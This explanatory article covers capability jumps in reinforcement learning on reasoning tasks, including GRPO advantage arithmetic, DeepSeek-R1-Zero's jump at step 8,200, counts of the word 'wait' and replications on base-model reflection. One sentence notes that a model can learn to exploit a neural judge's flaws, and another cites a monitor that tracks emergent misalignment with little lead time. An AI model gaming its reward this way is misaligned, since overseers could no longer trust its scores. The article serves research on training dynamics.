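# Capability jumps during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

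## How reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks works, and what counts as a warning

A capability jump during reinforcement learning is a fast change in what a language model can do, or in how it writes, within a single training process, or run. Developers now routinely train language models on mathematics, code and logic puzzles by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Some of these runs show a long flat stretch and then a steep rise. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that began to write the word "wait" far more often partway through its run. A jump is easy to see on a finished chart, but it is harder to tell whether there was any measurable warning during the run. Answering that question requires some knowledge of how such a run works.

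### Base models and checkable answers

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Given a problem, a base model writes something that resembles a solution and is sometimes right. DeepSeek trained the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that this text included much mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written. The base model therefore has many habits of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, so a behaviour that appears during that training is not necessarily new to the model.

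Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) repeats one cycle thousands of times. The model samples several answers to each question in a batch, each with a reasoning trace and a final result. An automatic check gives each answer a reward. An algorithm then updates the model's weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely, and the next cycle begins with the updated model.

The check is ordinary software. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. A parser can also misread formulas, so Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, rewrote their questions to have whole-number answers. For example, a problem with the answer 11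 − 2√6 became one that asks for 11 + 2 + 6, or 19. This procedure doesn't grade the reasoning, so the wording of a trace changes only because some wordings turn up more often in answers that pass the check.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, usually needs a second network of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

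A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens in that answer, and a negative one lowers it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run sampled 16 answers per question. If one of them is correct, the mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), about 0.242. The correct answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formulas for rewards of 0 and 1, which are √((1−p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1−p)) for a wrong one, where p is the share of correct answers in the group. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with the factor N/(N−1) that appears in *SPPO* (2026),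 produces +3.75 and −0.25 instead.

With eight correct answers out of 16 the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a lone success carries almost four times the weight of a success that half the group shares. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The decisive line of algebra and a stray "wait" get the same push, which means that a verbal habit can spread because it accompanies correct answers, whether or not it helps to produce them. (The way GRPO averages this push over tokens also affects how long answers become.)

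If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, call this advantage collapse. They give the chance that a group avoids it as 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, where p here is the chance that a single answer is correct and G is the group size. For small p, this is roughly G × p. With groups of 16, a question that the model solves once in 100 attempts produces a mix of right and wrong answers about 15% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a question it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

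DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run used 32 questions for each update, with 16 answers per question, or 512 answers in total. If the model had solved each question only once in 10,000 attempts, a correct answer would have turned up about once in 20 updates. This arithmetic alone favours a plateau followed by a rise. While success is rare, the model learns nothing from most of the computation. Each success makes the next one more likely, and groups of answers that the model can learn from become proportionally more common. An increase in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% is a tenfold improvement, but it is invisible on an ordinary reward curve.

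Many runs add a small reward for correct formatting, so when the answers in a group are all wrong but differ in format, the update teaches formatting and no mathematics. Yu and colleagues discarded groups that were all right or all wrong and kept sampling until the batch was full, which reached the same accuracy in fewer steps. This doesn't help with questions the model never solves. GRPO also limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, commonly to a factor of 1.2. Yu and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while the limit hardly matters for a token at 0.9. The limit is another reason rare reasoning steps become more common only slowly at first.

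### What a run's log contains

The reward curve plots the average reward on the training questions against steps. Accuracy on held-out questions, which the run never trains on, is a separate curve and doesn't always follow the reward. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with held-out accuracy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

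Accuracy in turn depends on how many attempts count. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, then pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, is p. The chance that at least one of k answers is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

provided the attempts are independent. At p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% and pass@100 is 63%. For a whole set of questions, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, average this quantity over the questions, and the average can hide a great deal. Take two models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves half of the questions and never the rest, so its pass@8 is also 50%. The other solves every question half of the time, and its pass@8 is 99.6%.

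It is hard to establish that a model's success rate on a question is truly zero. Wang and colleagues note that when 128 attempts at a question all fail, the real success rate may still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, nearly a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct answer. A model can therefore learn steadily during training from questions it never answered correctly in a fairly thorough test beforehand.

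Response length and word counts measure the text of an answer, not whether it is correct. Length is the average number of tokens per answer. Yu and colleagues track it because longer answers leave room for more complex reasoning, but they saw it stall or decline for long periods, so they interpret it only together with accuracy. Word counts track terms such as "wait" that often accompany a change of direction in a trace. They take almost no effort to collect, but a researcher has to choose the words, and a list drawn up after reading the finished model's answers could not have served as a warning during the run.

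Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the entropy is −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The training log records the average over all tokens in a batch. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models without any measure to keep entropy from falling. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. When entropy is very low, probability is concentrated on a few tokens and the model rarely samples new lines of reasoning. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this collapse to the limit on probability changes,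 training on samples from an older version of the model, and the diversity of the training data.

A fall in entropy that coincides with a gain in accuracy is only another sign of the gain. Cui and colleagues did use entropy to predict accuracy. They fitted a curve relating the two on the first 36 steps of their runs with Qwen2.5 models, and it matched accuracy over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point on average. But the curve doesn't predict when the model will reach a given entropy, and it describes smooth progress without jumps. They also acknowledge that the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. After loosening the limit on rare tokens, Yu and colleagues saw better performance when entropy rose slowly. Cui and colleagues' derivation allows for both results, because rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare one raises it.

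### What "jump" can mean

A jump is a change that is fast compared with the rest of the run, but people use the word for different kinds of events. Sometimes the model starts solving held-out questions that it used to fail. Even then, pass@1 may rise sharply while pass@k at a large k barely changes, and researchers disagree about whether such a rise adds a skill or makes an existing one reliable. Sometimes only behaviour changes, such as when answers get longer or a word becomes common, whether or not accuracy improves.

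A model's score can jump without a jump in its ability. Verma describes an evaluation whose ordering changed when he enlarged it from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, chance typically shifts a score on 36 questions by about eight percentage points and a score on 500 questions by about two, so noise on a small test set can look like a real jump. Engineers can also cause a jump by changing the training settings partway through, a decision that no one could predict from the earlier training curves. DeepSeek did this when it raised the maximum answer length at step 8,200 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run.

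### Foreshadowing and recording

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with tipping points. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, argue that nobody can quantify the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. Missed events and false alarms do different kinds of harm, and the length of the warning determines which responses are still possible. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, defines the corresponding terms for training runs. The event is when a measured ability first crosses a fixed threshold, and a signal may raise only one alarm. Lead time is the training step of the event minus the training step of the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs in which the signal raises an alarm but the ability never crosses the threshold.

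A signal foreshadows a jump if it appears early enough before the jump to be useful, does not appear in runs without a jump, and can be identified without knowing the outcome. A signal that changes at the same time as the jump only shows that the jump is happening.

How much lead time is useful depends on what someone would do with it, since pausing a run takes less notice than carrying out a new set of safety tests. It must at least exceed the gap between two measurements. Lead times given in "steps" can be ambiguous. In the run by Yu and colleagues, each round of sampling fed 16 weight updates, so ten steps could mean ten updates or 160. A signal can also rank runs correctly by when an ability will appear and still give little notice. In Howe's experiments with small language models, which involved no reinforcement learning, a rule based on the training loss ranked the runs as well as a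 precursor inside the network did. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability, while the loss rule gave a median of 50 steps' notice, so Howe calls it a nowcast.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports an even clearer case of a monitor that tracks a change accurately but doesn't predict it. The monitor uses a model's internal state to estimate how far harmful behaviour has spread beyond the task in the training examples. In the 24 runs where both the estimate and the observed behaviour crossed the danger threshold, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed in four, at the same time in 16 and afterwards in four, giving a median lead of zero.

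False alarms are the hardest part to judge from published work, because counting them requires runs in which no jump occurred, and Verma remarks that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. A run without a jump can also mislead if it stopped too soon. The condition about the outcome rules out thresholds such as "half of the run's highest score", which nobody can compute while the run is going. This problem is easy to miss on a finished chart, and Howe dropped such definitions after they had failed twice.

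Suppose a team trains ten copies of a model on timetabling puzzles and measures them every ten steps. In six runs, accuracy on held-out puzzles stays below 2% for a long time and then crosses 50% at step 650; in the other four it never rises. Response length starts to climb at step 640 in the six successful runs, only one measurement earlier, so it records the jump rather than foreshadowing it. The word "check" becomes common at step 300, 350 steps before the jump, but it does so in all ten runs and therefore can't distinguish the successful runs from the failed ones. The share of answers that satisfy at least half of a puzzle's constraints passes 20% at step 450 in the six successful runs and never does in the other four. If the team fixed that 20% threshold before training began, this signal foreshadowed the jump by 200 steps. The evidence would still be weak, because a signal that gives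 a false alarm in half of all failed runs would give none in four failed runs about one time in 16.

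## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a long run with a jump at step 8,200

DeepSeek has published measurements from only one run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so there are no repeats or failed runs to compare it with. It described the run in a January 2025 preprint and in a revised version published in Nature that September. The revised version adds that DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. DeepSeek attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length at that step to this change. The word "wait" became common at about the same time.

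### The run

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek applied GRPO to it without first training it on worked examples. The run took 10,400 steps with 512 sampled answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a training time of about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, which is a little over a minute per step.

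The model earned rewards for correct results and for correct format, which required it to write its reasoning between two tags and then give the answer. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network as a judge, because a model in a long run can learn to exploit such a judge's flaws. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. DeepSeek left out any request to check the work or try a second method, to see which habits the training would produce by itself. Training also penalized the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

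Unlike in the runs with a long flat start, the model had something to learn from immediately. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for Nature, notes in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method needs a base model that already guesses well. DeepSeek-V3-Base did, with an initial pass@1 of 15.6% on the competition problems that DeepSeek used as a test. A question with that success rate gives both right and wrong answers in about 93% of groups of 16. Success rates vary widely between questions, but a model at this level has plenty of questions to learn from.

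### Accuracy before and after the revision

The test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. It has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In the revised paper, pass@1 rises from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from 4.7 problems solved on average to 23.4. The January version gave a final score of 71.0%, or 21.3 problems, about two fewer than the revised paper.

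For each measurement on the January curve, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems, 480 in all, so chance in the sampling typically moves a score by two points or less. A seven-point rise is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise. But with so few problems, a model that becomes reliable on two of them gains as much as one that improves slightly on all 30.

The January charts covered only the earlier part of the run, and their curves had not levelled off. In *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, an Interconnects newsletter commentary on the preprint, the writer thought accuracy and length could both have kept rising with more training. The natural reading is that 71.0% comes from an earlier stage of the run and 77.9% from its end, but the other published scores complicate this.

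| Test | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 71.0% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), pass@1 | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), pass@1 | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), pass@1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1444 | 1444 |

In the revised table, two of the five scores changed and the other three, including the contest rating of 1444, are identical to the last digit. DeepSeek probably carried some of the old numbers over, since a later version of the model would be unlikely to get exactly the same rating. If so, the table mixes two stages of training and can't show whether the late gain extended to programming.

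A breakdown of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, shows the gradual part of the run more clearly. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78% to 95%, and level 5, the hardest, from about 55% to 90%. The higher levels have roughly 100 problems each, but level 1 has only 43, so the last few points of error there amount to one or two problems. Someone tracking only the easier levels would have concluded that training had finished early, while accuracy on the hardest problems still had far to rise.

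DeepSeek does not mention a jump at step 8,200 when describing the MATH results. Most of these scores were close to their ceiling, and easier problems are less likely to need answers longer than 32,768 tokens. If the length limit was lowering scores, it should have lowered them most on harder tests such as AIME.

### What a longer limit does

An answer that reaches the length limit stops before giving a final result, so it fails the check however good its reasoning was. Under GRPO, every token in that answer then becomes less likely if other answers to the same question succeed.

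Raising the length limit has two effects. On the first step, some answers that would have been cut off can finish, and some of those are correct, so accuracy and average length both rise before the weights have changed. Over the following steps, GRPO starts to reward long answers that it used to penalise, so the model learns to write more of them and perhaps to use the extra space better. On a chart of 10,400 steps, the immediate rise and the later learning can easily look like one event.

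Suppose accuracy was 71.0% just before the change and rose to 77.9% only because more answers had room to finish. About 29% of answers were wrong at 71.0%, so nearly a quarter of those would have to be answers that were cut off by the length limit and would otherwise have been correct. That is possible on a hard test, but DeepSeek has not published the share of answers that reached the limit. According to the January version, answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which suggests that a typical answer fitted comfortably and that the limit affected only the longest ones.

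The size of the jump may also depend on the token limit used in testing. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for its benchmark results but doesn't specify whether the same cap applied to the AIME curve recorded during training. If it did, none of the jump on that curve can come from test answers having more space, and the model must have learned something from training with the longer limit. If the test cap rose with the training cap, part of the jump is a change in the measurement. Testing the model from step 8,200 on the same problems under both limits would separate the two effects, but DeepSeek has published no such comparison.

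The revised paper is also inconsistent about length. DeepSeek attributes the jump at step 8,200 to the new limit, but credits the growth in thinking time over the whole run "solely" to the model's own adaptation. The second explanation can't be right for the jump, which followed an engineer's change to the limit. It could be right for the first 8,200 steps, although the way GRPO averages over tokens can also lengthen answers.

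### The counts of reflective words

To measure reflection, DeepSeek asked three people to think of words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025), the combined count rises gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages.

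The two curves are compatible because "wait" is a small part of the total. The axis for all ten words runs to 14,000 and the one for "wait" to 1,400, so even at its peak "wait" probably made up only about a tenth of the count. It could therefore go from almost absent to very common without much changing the total, which also includes "but" and "however".

Both charts show counts rather than rates per thousand tokens, which matters most for the combined curve. If answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, they could easily contain five to seven times as many reflective words with no increase in their frequency per token, which may even have fallen. The combined count therefore adds little to the length curve as evidence of a change in the model's reasoning.

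### Does the new limit explain the spike in "wait"?

Longer answers alone are a poor explanation for the rise in "wait". At a constant rate per token, doubling the length of every answer would only have doubled a count that was still low. Either the word became more frequent throughout the answers, or it was concentrated in the added text.

The second possibility is realistic. A model that has spent 30,000 tokens on a problem without settling on a result is likely to be rechecking its work, which is when it would write "wait". The old limit cut those passages off at token 32,768, but the new one let a single answer continue for up to another 32,768 tokens. At one "wait" per 100 tokens, that would add about 330 to the count. Four such answers would add about 1,300, nearly the full height of the chart. DeepSeek doesn't specify how many answers each point on the chart covers, so a spike could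 come from a general change in style or from a few answers that repeatedly recheck the same work. The share of answers that contain "wait" at least once would distinguish these cases.

Training under the new limit could also have made "wait" more frequent. Long answers with repeated checks could now reach a correct result, and GRPO would then have made all their tokens more likely, including "wait". In that case, the new limit would have caused the spike over several hundred updates rather than immediately.

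There is also a case that "wait" would have become common anyway. Its use had started by about step 4,000, long before the change at step 8,200, and reinforcement learning tends to multiply small frequencies. A word whose frequency doubles every 800 steps becomes 32 times as common between steps 4,000 and 8,000. On a linear axis, which DeepSeek's chart uses, that steady growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. On a logarithmic axis, steady doubling is a straight line, so the chart would show whether the growth rate changed at step 8,200.

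The timing suggests that the change in the limit was at least part of the cause, since the spike came so close to it. But the written description places the spike "after step 8000", a round number 200 steps before the change. If the count was already soaring at step 8,100, the change at step 8,200 could not have started the rise. Continuing training from step 8,200 with the old limit and counting the word again would settle the question. Outsiders can't repeat the run exactly because DeepSeek has not released its training data, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes.

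A real rise in the use of "wait" would not necessarily mean more reflection. The model may have started to write "wait" where it used to write "but" or "however", which would be consistent with a jump in one word and a smooth total. It also mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and all ten counted words are English. The count therefore misses reflection in Chinese, and a shift towards English would raise it even if the model reflected no more than before.

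### The "aha moment"

Much of the run's fame comes from one reasoning trace, in which the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. It squared the equation twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. After some further work it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went through the problem again from the original equation.

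Checking is useful on this problem because squaring introduces false solutions. The four roots of the last equation add up to zero, but only one of them solves the original, and the correct sum is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The published excerpt breaks off before that point, while the model is squaring both sides for the second time, as it did on its first attempt. The excerpt therefore shows the model starting over, but not finding a better method or correcting its result.

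DeepSeek took the "aha moment" trace from "an intermediate version" of the model without giving the step. The revised paper presents the trace together with the statistics and describes the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait". But a single trace, which DeepSeek selected because it was striking, establishes only that the model produced such a passage at least once. It can't show when the model changed or whether such passages became more frequent. Its style may also be atypical, since it uses "I", and DeepSeek remarks elsewhere that R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided the first person. Science News further blurred the distinction between the trace and the statistics by saying that DeepSeek's researchers reported terms like "aha moment" becoming more frequent during training, but "aha" isn't among the ten words they counted.

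Scientific American reports that DeepSeek toned down its human-like descriptions of the model in response to reviewers' comments and added technical details. The January version had called the trace an aha moment for the researchers as well as the model, and a sign of the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning. Kambhampati remains unconvinced that the traces reveal how the model reaches its answers. Tangents and dead ends in a successful answer earn the same reward as the useful steps, so he calls it strange to train only on outcomes and then believe that the model has learned something about the process. The same doubt applies to the model's growing use of "wait".

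The referees also asked where the reasoning style came from. DeepSeek replied that its web data included AI-written text, but that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the method works without such copying. Either way, later tests showed that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning, so the run made an existing behavior more common.

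### What an observer could have predicted

At step 4,000, AIME accuracy, response length and the combined count of the ten listed words were all rising, and extending those curves would have given the right direction for each. The curves showed no sign of a sudden change, and "wait" was only beginning to appear. It isn't clear that anyone was counting it then. DeepSeek doesn't mention when the three people drew up the list, and it charted only one of the ten words separately, presumably because that word's curve stood out once the run was over.

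By step 7,000 the observer would have seen occasional uses of "wait" for up to 3,000 steps. If their frequency was growing at a steady rate, the observer could have used a logarithmic plot to forecast that the word would be common by about step 8,000. That forecast would have come 1,200 steps before the change of limit, or about 23 hours at the run's average speed. But it would have been a forecast about vocabulary, not accuracy. If the January score of 71.0% comes from before the change, the model had already made 55 of its eventual 62 points of improvement on AIME while hardly using "wait", so most of the gain didn't require the word and couldn't have been predicted from it.

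The jump at step 8,200 followed from DeepSeek's decision to double the token limit, which no curve could have revealed in advance. An observer who knew of the plan could have estimated the immediate gain by checking how many answers reached the existing limit and by running the model from step 7,000 on the test problems with 65,536 tokens. These checks would not have shown what the model would go on to learn after the change. Response length could not have served as an early warning, since it jumped at the same step as accuracy. DeepSeek published no training reward curve, entropy or other internal measurements for this run, so those possible signals remain untested.

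The remark in Interconnects that the numbers could still rise was a forecast from outside DeepSeek, made before the later steps were public. The numbers did rise, but the forecast didn't include a jump. Because DeepSeek changed the limit, nobody knows how far accuracy would have risen under the settings that produced the January charts.

DeepSeek trained a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, with the same number of answers per step and a limit of 32,768 tokens, but has not published a count of "wait" in that run. A count would help to show whether the word can become more common without a higher token limit, although the comparison would be imperfect because the smaller model started from a different base model.

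## Self-reflection before training: tests of base models and small replications

DeepSeek presented reflection as a behavior that R1-Zero developed during training. Within days of the January 2025 preprint, several groups applied the same method to models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and reported "aha moments" of their own. To show that training created this behavior, researchers also need to know how often the base model reflected beforehand.

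### The February 2025 pilot study

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Rho-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Llama 3 families. They sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperatures (higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more common), or 40,000 answers per model. They searched the answers for phrases that people had verified as signs of reflection, such as "recheck", "rethink" and "let's try again". They left out "wait" because a base model may write it while producing nonsense.

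Every family except Llama used such phrases without any reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 models used them most, and higher temperatures produced more of them.

Much of this reflection did not help. The team found four patterns in answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the model confirmed a correct answer, corrected a wrong one, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, or kept rechecking without giving a valid answer. The team calls the last two superficial self-reflection. In one example, the model correctly found x = 12 and then changed it to x = 4.

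In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers, but this is weaker evidence against reflection than it seems. In their March 2025 follow-up paper, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues measured this model's accuracy at 33% on the MATH-500 test with the same prompt template. At that accuracy, about two thirds of the phrases would appear in wrong answers even if reflection had nothing to do with correctness.

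For the pilot study, Liu and colleagues also trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle in which repeated attempts help. The base model already retried, mostly without success, and they conclude that training turned superficial reflection into effective reflection. If they are right, the important change during such a run is in how often retries succeed, which a count of reflective phrases can't measure.

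### DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero

The pilot study didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. For the March paper, Liu and colleagues ran that model on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt and reported "a decent amount of self-reflections". One answer contained the line "Aha! I can use this". Another, about Pascal's triangle, contained "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

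The team had tightened its detection since February. It searched for 15 terms, such as "reassess" and "double-check", and excluded "try again" and "wait" because both often gave false positives. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, classified the same answers separately. Each method made mistakes that the other could catch. The keyword search flagged an answer that proposed to increase a number k and "check again", which continues a search rather than reviewing earlier work. Another answer moved from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of both 3 and 4, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly labeled this as reflection. Requiring both methods to agree removes such errors but also misses real reflection that uses none of the 15 terms.

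A question counted as reflective if at least one of its eight answers contained reflection, which can make rare reflection look common. If 2% of answers contain reflection, about 15% of questions will count as reflective. The test therefore shows that the behaviour existed before R1-Zero's training run, but not that it was frequent.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. To test whether reflection helped, the team took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts and sampled 100 answers to each. It then compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of these questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others.

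Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. But R1-Zero solves about 96% of the problems in MATH-500, so on many questions both groups of answers were probably close to perfect, and reflection could do little to improve accuracy. A model may also be more likely to recheck after a slip, in which case the reflective answers had more mistakes to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reflection might still improve exploration during training, which they didn't test.

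### Replications that reported a change

Training can make a behaviour much more common even if it was present but rare in the base model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, and used GPT-4o to label the reasoning in the models' answers to olympiad problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, verification and enumeration (trying cases one by one) became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed because they showed these behaviours from the start. Most early replications used Qwen2.5 models, so they were poorly suited to showing reflection emerge.

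Mistral-Small-24B also solved more problems after training when given many attempts. Its pass@k on two competition tests rose by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on k, for k up to 128. This is hard to explain if training only made the model choose more reliably among answers it already produced.

In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model that answers questions about images, the base version of Qwen2-VL-2B, for 1,500 steps on synthetic questions about spatial relations. Its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 31% to 59%. They illustrate the aha moment with a trace in which the model states that a bed is not above a doorway and then writes, "But wait! I can think of something else." Like R1-Zero's famous trace, this is a single example, and the base model may already have produced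 such remarks.

The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of better reasoning. On questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, where guessing would score about 50%, the base model scored 0.16%. Its answers evidently weren't in a form the scoring software accepted, and Zhou and colleagues mention that it tended to write HTML code. After training it scored 54% on these questions, barely above chance. They also trained the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no aha moment and gave only short, trivial reasoning, but scored 66% on the whole test, higher than the trained base model.

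### Countdown: teaching the missing behaviours first

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this game for 250 steps with identical settings. Both started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

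To explain the difference, the team used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviours in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours much more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama did little of either. Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful answers.

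Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't establish the cause. The team therefore taught Llama the missing behaviours before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions to Countdown problems that displayed chosen behaviours, and the team fine-tuned the base models on sets of 1,000 solutions. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much during reinforcement learning as Qwen had.

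Two control experiments narrowed down the reason. In the first, the team primed Llama with either empty reasoning or placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real reasoning. It still finished at only 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. In the second, priming with examples that had the right behaviours but wrong final answers worked as well as priming with correct ones, so Llama could learn the way of searching it had lacked even from failed searches.

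When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification, which were useful for the game, and reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining.

Because the primed models had seen worked Countdown problems, they might just have learned how to play Countdown. To address this, the team instead continued Llama's pre-training on general mathematical web text, using one set of documents rich in the four behaviours and a control set with very little of them. A Qwen model rewrote both sets into the same question-and-answer format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the model trained on the behaviour-rich set matched Qwen, while the control model improved only slightly.

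These interventions are strong evidence that a model's initial behaviour can cause later improvement. However, they cover only one game, which is hard to play without trial and error. All five sets of behavioural examples included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification alone would have been enough.

The behaviours gave more warning of the rise in accuracy when measured before the run than during it. In Qwen, they increased at the same time as accuracy, so their increase gave no advance warning. The difference between the base models was measurable before the first step, about 30 steps before Qwen's accuracy rose. It indicated which model would improve more, but not when the improvement would happen.

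### Does behaviour before the run predict improvement?

The mathematics runs by Zeng and colleagues don't show the same pattern, so initial behaviour does not in general determine how much a model gains. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Reflective behaviour during the run | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | From almost none to about half of answers | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 |
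| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Low at first, then 3–4 times as common | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | High from the start | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | High from the start | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Low throughout | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low at first, then 3–4 times as common | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 |

Mistral-Small-24B started with almost no reflection and gained more than either Qwen model. Mistral-7B gained 13 points, mostly on grade-school problems, without becoming more reflective. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the conflict with the Countdown result, since a model can improve a lot at school mathematics just by making fewer slips. A model with almost no reflection also has some for training to amplify. In a batch of 512 answers, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers appears about five times.

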